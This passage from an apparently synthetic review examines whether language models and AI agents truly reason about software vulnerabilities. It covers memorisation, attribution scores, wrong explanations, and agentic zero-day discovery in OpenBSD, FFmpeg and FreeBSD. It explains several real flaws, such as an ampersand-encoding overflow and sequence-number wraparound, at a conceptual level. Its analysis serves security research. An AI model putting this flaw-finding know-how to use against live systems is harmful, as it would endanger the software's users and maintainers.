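The same design could help explain why Zhu and colleagues' agents wrote far fewer working exploits after routine restructuring of the code. If the losses were much smaller for vulnerabilities disclosed after the models' training cutoffs, memory of the original programs would be a likely cause. If the losses were the same before and after the cutoffs, the restructured code was probably harder to follow.

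### What these tests can miss

A model can benefit from something in its training data without being able to recite it. The small classifiers in the leakage experiment only label functions as vulnerable or not, so they can't recite anything, yet their scores rose steadily as more of the test set leaked.

Reciting a fix doesn't prove that memory raised a model's score, because the model might also be able to find the flaw without remembering the fix. To measure the effect of memory, an experimenter has to compare scores when the model can and can't rely on it, as in the leakage experiment or the disguised projects.

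A flaw disclosed after a model's training cutoff isn't necessarily new, because the code may be a copy of something older. Suppose a 2026 report describes an overflow in `save_title`, which a developer copied years earlier from `save_name`, a function whose overflow was reported before the cutoff. A model that had memorised the older report could recognise the same unchecked copy operation and name the flaw correctly without working out what the new program does. This would help the program's maintainers, but the model would be recalling an old answer.

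## Checking the reasons: influential lines and written explanations

Suppose two detectors both flag `save_name`, one because nothing limits `len` and the other because functions with `save` in their names are often vulnerable. The verdicts alone don't reveal this difference, so several groups have tried to check the reasons behind them. A small fine-tuned classifier outputs only a number, so researchers must estimate which parts of the code influenced that number. General-purpose models can write an explanation, which researchers can compare with the real flaw.

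### What influences a small classifier

CodeBERT and similar models process code in layers. Each layer updates the model's internal description of every token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the weights in that mixture are called attention. While processing `memcpy` in `save_name`, a model might take half of the new information from `buf`, 30% from `len` and the rest from elsewhere. CodeBERT has 12 layers and computes 12 sets of attention weights in each.

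Steenhoek and colleagues used attention in two ways. In attention analysis, they picked out the tokens at either end of the strongest attention links. Their second method, the interaction matrix, takes order into account. It has a row and a column for every token, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* estimates how likely the model is to focus on token *j* soon after token *i*. They also ran four standard attribution tools, which estimate how much each token contributed to the output.

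They fine-tuned CodeBERT, LineVul, UniXcoder and CodeT5 on four datasets, then compared the influential tokens with the "potentially vulnerable statements" they had counted, such as array accesses and pointer uses. If *M* is the set of influential tokens and *B* the set of tokens in those statements, the alignment score is

|*M* ∩ *B*| / |*M* ∪ *B*|,

the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The two sets were always the same size. If each has 30 tokens and they share 10, the score is 10/50, or 20%.

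Almost all the scores were below 50%. The medians were between 10% and 20% for attention analysis and the attribution tools, and about 10% at best for the interaction matrix. These figures are hard to judge because Steenhoek and colleagues do not report what a random choice would score. In a function where potentially vulnerable statements make up a third of the tokens, a random choice would also score about 20%. Their list of these statements is also rough. It omits `memcpy`, so a model that focused on the faulty copy in `save_name` would get no credit for it.

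A stricter comparison used buggy paths, the sequences of statements that the static analyser Infer reports as leading to a failure. The median scores were below 7%. This is better evidence that the models did not trace the flaws, because the labels in that dataset came from Infer's paths, so learning those paths would have helped the models predict the labels.

The team then tried to redirect the models by copying the potentially vulnerable statements to the front of each function. Alignment rose for every model and dataset, perhaps partly because the copied tokens counted towards it, but F1 rose in only 11 of 16 cases. The largest gain, 9.6 points, brought UniXcoder to 66.8%, still below the 69.6% that flagging everything would score on that dataset.

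### Influence on the flawed lines

A potentially vulnerable statement is usually harmless, so Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models*, compared influence with the lines that BigVul marks as flawed. Their measure is called Detection Alignment. Each line *l* gets an influence score *r*ₗ between 0 and 1, and *g*ₗ is 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other:

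DA = Σ min(*r*ₗ, *g*ₗ) / Σ max(*r*ₗ, *g*ₗ)

A detector influenced fully by the flawed lines and by nothing else scores 1. A vulnerable function that the detector misses scores 0. The team estimated influence in four ways, two of them based on attention, and tested every model on BigVul:

| Model | Trained on | F1 | Detection Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | BigVul | 0.40 | 0.09–0.12 |
| LineVul | BigVul | 0.91 | 0.09–0.12 |
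| CodeT5 | BigVul | 0.93 | 0.08–0.12 |
| CodeBERT | Devign | 0.13 | 0.10–0.12 |
| LineVul | Devign | 0.11 | 0.09–0.13 |
| CodeT5 | Devign | 0.10 | 0.09–0.14 |

The low alignment scores are weaker evidence against the models than they appear, because a model can score low even when the flawed line has the most influence. In a 20-line function with one flawed line, if that line has an influence of 1 and each of the others has 0.4, the score is 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.4), or 0.12. Many of the lines that BigVul labels as flawed are also harmless. In addition, 426 of the roughly 1,000 vulnerable functions were too long to fit in the models' input, so the flawed line may have been cut off.

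Comparing the rows avoids most of these problems. The models trained on Devign barely beat the F1 of 0.10 that flagging everything would get. LineVul and CodeT5 scored above 0.9 after training on BigVul, yet the flawed lines influenced them no more than they did the Devign models. This fits the evidence that LineVul relied on layout.

One example shows how hard it is to go further and identify the shortcut. CodeBERT, trained on Devign, correctly flagged a function in which `strcpy` copies a name of any length into a limited space. The influential lines were elsewhere, and one contained `memcpy`. Pintore and colleagues point out that `memcpy` appears in 766 of Devign's vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36, and suggest that the model learned to associate `memcpy` with danger. That may be right, but if `memcpy` is just as common in Devign's harmless functions, there would be no such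 association to learn.

### A right verdict with a wrong reason

The best-known early study of written explanations is *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* by Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023). Their framework, SecLLMHolmes, contains 228 code samples: 48 written by hand, 30 from real projects and 150 edited versions. They tested eight chat models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2, with 17 different prompts. A researcher wrote a reference explanation for each sample. A model's explanation counted as correct if it passed two of three comparisons with the reference: shared wording, similarity of meaning measured by another OpenAI model, and GPT-4's judgement.

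One of the handwritten functions replaces special characters in a piece of text with longer codes. Stripped to its essentials, it does this:

```c
char *encode(const char *in) {
    char *out = malloc(4 * 32 + 1);
    int n = 0;
    if (strlen(in) >= 32) exit(1);
    for (int i = 0; in[i]; i++) {
        if (in[i] == '&') { memcpy(out + n, "&amp;", 5); n += 5; }
        else out[n++] = in[i];
    }
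    out[n] = '\0';
    return out;
}
```

The buffer has 129 bytes, enough for 32 characters that each grow to four bytes, plus an end marker. But an ampersand grows to five bytes. Twenty-six ampersands pass the length check and need 130 bytes before the end marker, so the function writes past the end of the buffer.

PaLM 2's coding version correctly answered that the function could write out of bounds. Its explanation was that nothing checks the length of the input, but the `if (strlen(in) >= 32)` line does. A developer who trusted this explanation might add a second length check and leave the flaw in place. In a later run with the same prompt, the model answered that the function was safe because a variable tracked the position in the buffer. The variable does track the position, but nothing compares it with the buffer's size.

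GPT-4 was inconsistent on this function too. Depending on the prompt, it found the flaw in zero to seven of ten identical runs, and setting its randomness to zero did not make its answers consistent.

*Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the detailed counts for the edited samples. Trivial edits such as renaming and extra spacing turned GPT-4's answer from right to wrong on 12 of 84 samples with one prompt, and on none with two other prompts. GPT-4's answers also varied between identical runs, so the edits may not have caused some of those 12 changes.

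We learn more from deliberately misleading edits, because each one targets a particular shortcut. When the researchers renamed an unsafe function `non_vulnerable`, CodeLlama 34B went from right to wrong on 9 of 12 samples with one prompt. When they added a security function that did not fix the flaw, GPT-4 went from right to wrong on 5 of 9 samples with its best prompt.

Outright wrong reasons were fairly rare, accompanying about 2% of GPT-4's correct verdicts and 6% to 8% of those from four other models. But the prompts specified which type of flaw to look for, and an explanation with the right vocabulary could pass two of the three comparisons even if it gave the wrong cause.

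### How often the stated cause is wrong in real code

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on 114 known vulnerabilities in real projects. They supplied a vulnerable and a patched version of each, along with surrounding code such as callers and type definitions. GPT-5 drafted an account of each flaw's cause from the official description, the fix and the developers' discussions. For 100 of the flaws, two researchers worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's account and reached the same conclusion. They settled the other 14 by hand.

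Ten models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a verdict and a cause for every sample. GPT-5 then judged whether the cause matched the reference. It rejected explanations that were too general or that named the wrong variable, function or missing check. The researchers compared 400 of these judgements with their own and found that GPT-5 was wrong on 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches.

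| | Type of flaw not given | Type of flaw given |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 2,280 | 2,280 |
| Correct verdicts | 1,172 (51%) | 1,222 (54%) |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong cause | 406 | 319 |
| Share of correct verdicts | 34.6% | 26.1% |

Across both prompts, 30.3% of the correct verdicts came with the wrong cause for the flaw. In the paper's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function in which `strncpy` could read beyond the end of a block of memory, but it attributed the flaw to a later `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice.

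The 30.3% probably understates the problem for vulnerable code, because the correct verdicts include those on patched functions, which had no flaw to explain. When Llama 3.1 8B was not told the type of flaw, it flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but named the right cause in fewer than 10%, so it gave the wrong cause for at least seven in eight of those it flagged.

The table's second row shows that the ten models together did hardly better than guessing. Half the samples were vulnerable, so guessing would give 50% correct verdicts. Many of the models' correct verdicts must therefore have been lucky, and a lucky verdict will often come with a bad reason whether the model was matching patterns or reasoning poorly. Some of the "wrong" causes may also have been real flaws other than the one in the reference.

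Lu and colleagues also report that no model gave correct reasoning for both versions in more than 30% of the pairs. They infer that a model that identifies a flaw fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. That doesn't follow, because the 30% is a share of all pairs, including those where the model never found the flaw. A model that found 40% of the flaws and understood three quarters of their patches would score 30%.

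Agents did better in a small exploratory trial. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which could search the project themselves, had F1 scores of 78% and 81% when a flaw counted as found only if the stated cause was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without tools scored 70% to 75% on the paper's smaller test set of 114 samples, apparently the same set used for the agents.

### Twenty-six kinds of edit

To see whether correct reasoning survives changes to the code's appearance, Lu and colleagues took 100 programs from Juliet, the artificial test suite, and removed comments and names that gave away the answers. They then applied 26 kinds of meaning-preserving edit, including renaming and dead code, but left the flawed lines untouched. Every edited program had to compile and pass a review by two researchers. The scores are again F1 with a correct cause required:

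| Model | Original | Edited | Original, type of flaw given | Edited, type of flaw given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89% | 72% | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 58% | 87% | 71% |
| Grok 4 | 69% | 24% | 93% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 23% | 96% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 24% | 51% | 58% |
| Average of all ten | 53% | 27% | 62% | 48% |

The average loss was 26.7 percentage points without the type of flaw and 14.5 with it. Lu and colleagues say that any loss directly shows over-reliance on irrelevant features. But clutter can also hamper a sound method, and the models may have memorized some of the original programs because Juliet is public.

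The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest another cause. It lost 46 points when it had to find any flaw, but only 16 when the prompt named the type to look for. If the edits had made the flaw itself unrecognisable, naming the type should not have helped so much. The added code may instead have led the model to flag the wrong lines, which counts as a failure.

The researchers also read 400 explanations and sorted the mistakes into 12 types, in four groups:

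| Group | Types of mistake |
|---|---|
| Focus | Examines the wrong part of the code |
| Reading the code | Loses track of data; misjudges which lines run; misreads the logic of one function; misreads how functions interact |
| Argument | Ignores evidence against the conclusion; blames a superficial feature; starts from a false assumption; contradicts itself |
| Writing | Invents code; imagines a far-fetched attack; pads with generic text |

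GPT-5 then classified all 2,846 faulty explanations, agreeing fairly well with the human labels (kappa = 0.72). Mistakes in reading the code and in argument were the most common for every model, much as in TrapEval's similar list. The models ignored contrary evidence, such as a check already in the code, especially often and invented code less often. Only one of the 12 types of mistake, blaming a superficial feature, explicitly describes a shortcut, while a person honestly trying to follow the program could make any of the others.

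### Questions with fixed answers

Because free-form explanations are difficult to judge, *SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) uses 9,401 multiple-choice questions about programs based on Juliet. Some are about structure, such as whether changing one variable would affect a particular function call. Others are about what happens when the program is altered. For example, putting the whole body of `save_name` inside `if (0) { … }` would prevent the overflow but also stop the function from doing its job. The correct answer would be "harmless but broken", while a model that merely recognised an unchecked `memcpy` would answer "vulnerable".

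With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the 11 models, answered 69% of the structure questions correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo answered 64%. On the altered programs they scored 63% and 52%. The other nine scored 33% to 38%, about what guessing among the three main answers would give. Many models answered "vulnerable" even when the dangerous code was on a path that could never run. The imaginary Model B from the start of this report would do the same, because it detects the dangerous operation but cannot determine whether it does any harm.

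Li, Branco and colleagues conclude that language models mostly match patterns when they analyse vulnerabilities. That is plausible for the models and questions they tested. But the team limited each answer to 50 tokens, too few for a model to work through a program before choosing, and left out OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, because of its cost.

The team's argument that CodeQwen 1.5 chose correct repairs without any real understanding is also weaker than it looks. The argument is based on the model choosing the right repair for 34% of the programs but scoring 0% for consistency. To score for consistency, a model must also identify the safe version of the same program as safe. CodeQwen 1.5 called every program vulnerable, so its consistency would have been zero however well it chose repairs.

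### Whether an explanation describes the computation

Ullah and colleagues call an explanation faithful when both the answer and the reason given for it are correct. Research on how models work usually uses the word more strictly, for an explanation that describes what actually produced the answer. If a model recognised `save_name` from a published report, flagged it for that reason, and then wrote a correct paragraph about the missing length check, its explanation would be correct but not faithful in the stricter sense.

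Sometimes a model's verdict does not follow from its explanation. In one of Ullah and colleagues' examples, PaLM 2 was given a function that blocks semicolons in commands. It wrote that an attacker could use other special characters to inject a command, then labeled the code safe. Each of the five models in their main results gave between 16 and 31 wrong verdicts alongside a correct reason. Also, if a model outputs its verdict before any reasoning, the explanation that follows cannot have produced that verdict.

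Lu and colleagues trained models to write their reasoning as numbered steps, each citing the earlier steps it depends on. When a correct cause was required, Qwen3-8B's F1 was 71% with this training and 66% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and no such training. The format makes gaps in an argument easier to spot, but a model could still write orderly steps for a verdict it had reached in some other way.

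Attention has a similar limitation. A high weight shows that information moved from one token to another, but later layers may discard it. By the later layers, the representation of a closing bracket may also contain information about a `memcpy` several lines earlier, so attention to the bracket doesn't necessarily mean that the model is using the bracket itself. Steenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that attention shows only correlation. Linear probes can recover code metrics or traces of a patch from a model's activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

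A wrong explanation doesn't show which shortcut a model used, or whether it used one, because different errors can produce the same text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified `sprintf` as the problem, it may have associated `sprintf` with danger, miscalculated the size of a buffer, or memorized that the code it was checking had a flaw, but not which one.

A better test is to change what the explanation cites. If a model flags `save_name` because nothing limits `len`, adding the missing check should remove that objection. In the study by Pinzger and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 usually named the real flaw in the vulnerable version and rarely did so in the patched one, so its explanations depended on something that the patches changed. An experimenter could test whether that was the flaw itself or only the presence of a check by inserting the useless check `if (len > 640) return;` and seeing whether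 the model still objects.

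## Finding vulnerabilities nobody had reported

All the tests so far compare a model's answer with an existing label, patch or reference explanation. An unreported flaw has none of these, so a model that finds one can't be remembering a public report or fix. Such a discovery is therefore the strongest evidence against the view that models only recall known vulnerabilities. Anyone can check it without a label by running the program and seeing whether it fails.

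Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies on this argument. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that they turned to real software partly because a model might remember the flaws in older benchmarks. They conclude that if a model finds a zero-day, a flaw nobody knew about, the discovery must be genuine. Looking for zero-days goes further than testing on flaws disclosed after a model's knowledge cutoff, where the tester already knows what there is to find.

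### How an agent differs from a classifier

Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues ran it in Claude Code, which let the model open files and run commands. They put each project's source code and a working copy of the program on an isolated system with no internet access, and essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability.

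Claude first rated every file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet would get a 5. Separate agents then each took one file, starting with the highest-rated. An agent would read the code, guess at a flaw, run the program to test the guess, and repeat as needed. It then output either a statement that it had found nothing or a report with an input that demonstrated the flaw. A final agent read each report and discarded flaws that were real but trivial.

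A classifier given only `save_name` can't check whether the callers limit `len`. An agent can search the project for those callers and may find one that takes the length straight from a network packet. The agent can then send the running program a 200-byte name and observe the result.

The agent's task is also easier in one respect, because it doesn't have to judge every function. In a test on vulnerable-patched pairs, a detector that flags the patched version gets the whole pair wrong. An agent can test a wrong guess and drop it, so the guess never appears in the results.

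### What a crash or a proof can confirm

Carlini and colleagues confirmed memory errors with AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds a check to each memory access and stops the program at the first invalid one. On `save_name`, it would stop the program at the `memcpy` and report a write past the 64th byte. The team had earlier used Claude Opus 4.6 and this kind of confirmation to find 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them real.

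The crash has to happen in the real program, though. If an agent writes a small test that calls `save_name` directly with a length of 200, the test will crash even if every caller in the actual program limits the length to 64. A crash also doesn't show how serious a flaw is, so Anthropic hired security professionals to review the most severe findings. They gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, and differed by at most one level in 98%.

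Some flaws never cause a crash. If `save_name` stored a name in another user's record, the program would run normally and still be insecure. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, because the program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, and says automated tools rarely detect them. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify. The best-confirmed discoveries therefore provide more evidence about memory errors than about flaws such as missing permission checks.

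A crash can confirm that code is vulnerable, but no number of runs without a crash can confirm that it is safe. A machine-checked proof can, because a program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step is valid. A proof checker would accept the following argument that the copy in the repaired `save_name` stays inside the buffer. If `len` is above 64, the function returns before the copy. Otherwise, the copy writes at most 64 bytes into a 64-byte buffer.

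If the useless check `if (len > 640) return;` replaced the repair, the second case would have to cover lengths from 65 to 640. The claim is false for those lengths, so no valid proof would exist. A model that had only learned to associate a check before a copy with safe code would fail here.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from test programs, or entry points, written for fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to look for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 such entry points that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

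*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article from OpenNET, reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude found them during formal verification work that produced about 180 million lines of proofs.

These proofs are strong evidence of reasoning about the code. A proof about one compiled program has to fit that program's instructions, so a remembered answer about a similar program would fail the check. Claude may have needed many attempts, and the proof software may have filled in many steps automatically, but the check would still reject a wrong claim.

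A proof establishes only the properties in its specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point about AI-written proofs in general in *The proof is in the spec* (their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification services). For example, the proof for `save_name` doesn't establish whether `src` holds `len` bytes. Anthropic's proofs assume a simplified model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and don't cover library functions that the test programs never call.

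### What the agents found

The oldest flaw Carlini and colleagues describe went unreported for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD numbers the data it sends over a network and keeps a list of gaps, meaning data the other computer hasn't yet confirmed receiving. One step in the code would fail only if a number came both before the start of a gap and after the highest number confirmed so far. That looks impossible, because the gap starts before the highest confirmed number.

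But these numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and the code determines which of two comes first by taking the shorter way round. Suppose the gap starts at 12 o'clock and the highest confirmed number is 2 o'clock. Then 7 o'clock counts as both before the gap and after the highest number, because it is five hours from each. The code lacked a check to reject numbers this far away, so an attacker could use one to crash the machine.

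A detector that looked for dangerous operations would find few signs of this flaw, because it comes from a combination of a missing check, a method of comparison and an unusual state of the list. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

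Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw of a different kind in FFmpeg, the video software whose code makes up part of Devign. The program used the number 65,535 to mean "no owner", but a counter of real owners could also reach 65,535. Fuzzers had tested FFmpeg heavily for years without finding the flaw.

The third flaw was in FreeBSD, another operating system, and closely resembles `save_name`. The function `svc_rpc_gss_validate` copied data from the network into a 128-byte buffer without checking that it would fit. The first 32 bytes were already in use, which left 96, and the data could be up to 400 bytes long. FreeBSD's *rpcsec_gss* (2026), the commit that repaired the flaw, adds the missing check and credits Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic with the report, so there is evidence for the discovery besides Anthropic's own account.

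### Grading the claims

Most reports of systems finding previously unreported vulnerabilities come from companies that sell those systems. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) sorted these reports by quality in *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* ("SoK" means "systematisation of knowledge"), which covers evidence up to 7 November 2026. For each of four tasks, they asked how much of the work a system did alone and how often its results held up. They called results "capable" if most held up and "expert" if about nine in ten did or, where an expert's rate was known, if the system matched it. They also distinguished between a developer's own report, a report with checkable details, and a report that an outside party had confirmed.

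| Task | Best result on real software without human intervention | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | Expert, even in code that experts had examined for years | Outside confirmation |
| Confirming or rejecting a suspected vulnerability | Expert, even in code that experts had examined for years | Outside confirmation |
| Writing a fix | Expert | Checkable details |
| Judging a fix | Expert | Mostly developers' own reports |

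The rating for finding vulnerabilities in well-examined code is based on results from Mythos Preview, a restricted model. Outside security firms assessed 1,752 of its findings and confirmed 90.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model anyone can download, has also shown this capability. In October 2026, 94.5% of the reports that a published tool produced with it on one production codebase proved true.

Claude models did most of the reading and scoring for this study, in which an Anthropic model has one of the top ratings. However, two of the researchers reviewed all the entries and agreed with the automated rating of autonomy for 90% of those they kept.

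All these percentages measure precision, the share of reported flaws that were confirmed. Lbath and colleagues chose precision because outsiders can check every reported finding, while nobody knows how many flaws a system missed. Precision also depends heavily on who filters the reports. It ranged from about 5% for the reports that the networking tool curl received in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library.

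### The dispute over the FreeBSD flaw

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, two security companies tested whether ordinary models could find the same flaws. AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, and Semgrep sells code-scanning tools. They reached nearly opposite conclusions about the FreeBSD flaw, largely because they tested different things.

Fort (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, describes a first test in which AISLE gave eight models, some of them small and cheap, the FreeBSD function on its own and told them that the length came from a network packet. All eight found the overflow. Fort concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

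After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the patched function, Fort ran the vulnerable and patched versions through the models up to three times each. The models found the flaw in every recorded run on the vulnerable version, but they also reported a flaw in 13 of the 19 runs on the patched version. Of the seven models with results for the patched version, only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was right every time.

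The most common objection to the patched version was that a negative length might pass the new check. The length is declared as a type that can't be negative, but that declaration was missing because it is in another file. The missing context doesn't excuse the error, though. Fort points out that the objection would be wrong even without that declaration, because C's rules for this comparison treat a negative number as a very large one.

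Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times each. The flaw was the main finding in only 2 of 40 runs, both by GPT-5.4. When the models received just the function, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the flaw in all eight runs, and Qwen 3.6 Plus did so in seven. The results for DeepSeek R1 are unclear because the text reports no successes but the run-by-run table shows four.

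Semgrep's scoring was strict. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven of its eight whole-file runs, but only after naming a different problem, so Semgrep counted none of these mentions as a main finding. For full marks, the model also had to give the size of the overflow, which depends on a limit set elsewhere in the program.

AISLE then tried whole files too. *System Over Model* (Fort) describes a simple tool that has a model write a security briefing on each file, look for flaws, and then review each suspected flaw several times while searching the rest of the project. The tool never runs the program. Six models analyzed the vulnerable file three times each and found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs.

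| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw found | Same flaw reported after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, first test | The function and the source of the length | All 8 models | 13 of 19 runs |
| Semgrep, function | The function | 8 of 8 runs for three of the five models | Not tested |
| Semgrep, whole file | The file and a short request | Main finding in 2 of 40 runs | Not tested |
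| AISLE, second test | The file, with several rounds of analysis and review | 13 of 18 runs | 1 of 18 runs |

AISLE's first test measures whether a model can recognise a flaw when given the right function and the fact that makes it dangerous. Fort calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. Semgrep's whole-file test measures whether a model can find the flaw in a long file in one attempt. GPT-5.4 found it in two of eight runs of Semgrep's test and in all three runs with AISLE's tool, so repeated analysis and review probably help a great deal. But AISLE's tool could report several flaws per file, whereas Semgrep counted only the main one. AISLE also wrote its prompts after the flaw was public and designed them for memory errors.

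The first row of the table is also weak evidence of reasoning, because an unchecked copy into a small buffer looks dangerous, and most of these models still called the function dangerous after the fix. The OpenBSD flaw was a better test. Only one of Fort's eight models, again GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole flaw from the isolated code, and Qwen3 32B called the code robust. In Semgrep's function-only test, Opus 4.6 explained all three parts of the flaw in one of eight runs and two parts in the other seven, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw in every run.

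Fort's other test used a short Java program that looks like a textbook example of code that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The program is safe because it puts the user's text in a list and then takes out a different, harmless item. Most of the more than 25 models flagged it as vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to trace the list and picked the wrong item, which is a failure of reasoning and not necessarily a surface match. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were right in all three attempts. This is only one program, and Fort reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, gets it right.

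### False alarms on single functions

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms on a larger set of 150 functions in C, Java and Python. The models had no tools. A vulnerable function counted as found only if the model also named the right type of weakness.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found | Harmless functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
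| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 74% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 45.8% |
| SuperIntel's specialised model | 85% | 9.7% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 10% to 50% for the six general-purpose models. Its authors built the specialised model in the last row and argue that security needs such models, so they have a stake in the result. The specialised model's lead over Codex 5.3 is also small and could easily be due to chance. The published rates imply that, of 72 harmless functions, Codex flagged 11 and the specialised model flagged 7.

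Even the lower false-positive rates would be a serious problem in practice. In a project with 20,000 functions, where 3% are vulnerable, Codex 5.3 would raise about 3,000 false alarms and Gemini 3 Flash about 9,000. Roughly one in seven of Codex's alarms would be real, compared with one in 18 of Gemini's.

These figures are compatible with the 90.6% precision of Mythos Preview's assessed findings. Mythos is a different model, and it could also read the rest of the program, test its guesses and drop those that failed. A model that is wrong six times out of seven on first reading could still report mostly real flaws if a reliable check removes the errors.

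### What a new flaw can prove

A model can't have memorised a report of a zero-day, but the flaw may resemble an older one that was reported. The cert.dk entry for CVE-2007-3999 describes a buffer overflow in `svcauth_gss_validate`, a function in the Kerberos login software. The FreeBSD function has nearly the same name, handles the same kind of network message and contained the same kind of error. Mythos Preview may have learned about the Kerberos flaw in training and recognised the similar one in FreeBSD, much like the case of the copied `save_title` function described earlier.

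One of AISLE's discoveries has a similar history. AISLE's tool found a bug in the same part of the system, and FreeBSD's maintainer confirmed it. Fort describes the bug as a missing fix from 2017 that the static analyser Coverity had prompted. The fix presumably already existed in related code.

Carlini and colleagues are right that Mythos Preview could not have memorised a report of the FreeBSD flaw, but their argument doesn't rule out that it remembered a pattern from similar flaws. Human experts also look for known kinds of mistake when they read new code. Remembering a pattern can suggest where to look, but someone still has to establish that nothing else in FreeBSD limits the length. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws are harder to explain this way because they depend on details specific to each program, although wrapped numbers and badly chosen markers are also familiar mistakes.

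The code itself was public in all three cases, so Mythos Preview had probably trained on it. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, points out that models work best on software similar to their training data, such as popular open-source projects. Results from FreeBSD may not apply to the software in a medical device.

Tools also contribute to these discoveries. A fuzzer doesn't understand the program it tests, yet OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, had reported nearly 24,000 bugs by 2021, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues collected. Finding a new flaw and confirming it with a crash therefore doesn't require reasoning.

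But the agents must contribute more than random guessing, because they found flaws that years of fuzzing had missed. Anthropic regularly runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source projects and grades the worst crash. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, while Mythos Preview caused 595 in those grades. A crash detector alone can't explain that difference between models. As further evidence, Zhu and colleagues' agents wrote working inputs without running the program.

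Published successes are also a selected sample. To check AISLE's tool, Fort ran it on 15 flaws that the company had found in OpenSSL, an encryption library. It reliably detected only "a handful" of them, and the article's main example is the one it detected most reliably. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's maintainer describes a Mythos search that found one vulnerability. Other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl, so perhaps few flaws remained, but nobody can tell how many Mythos missed.

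According to the essay on Schneier's site, readers can't judge whether the published examples are typical without knowing the false-alarm rate of Mythos's unfiltered output. The 90.6% true positive rate doesn't provide this, because it covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard separates these from "candidates", meaning every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before any review. Carlini and colleagues say that they sent the most severe findings for review first.

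AISLE's scan of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, shows how much such filtering can hide. The tool read about 35,000 files, and hundreds of suspected flaws remained after its review. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 ranked highest and reported that "a number" were real. The article doesn't give that number or the number of false findings among the rest.

False-alarm counts would help separate the model's contribution from that of its tools. Suppose one agent tests 110 guesses, another tests 10,000, and each reports only the 100 that prove to be real flaws. The first agent's guesses were right 91% of the time, compared with 1% for the second. The first must have understood a good deal about the code, while the second could have flagged everything that looked dangerous and relied on the crash detector to pick out the real flaws. A candidate count like Anthropic's can't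 fully distinguish the two agents, because it combines crashes with untested suspicions and leaves out guesses that an agent tested and dropped.
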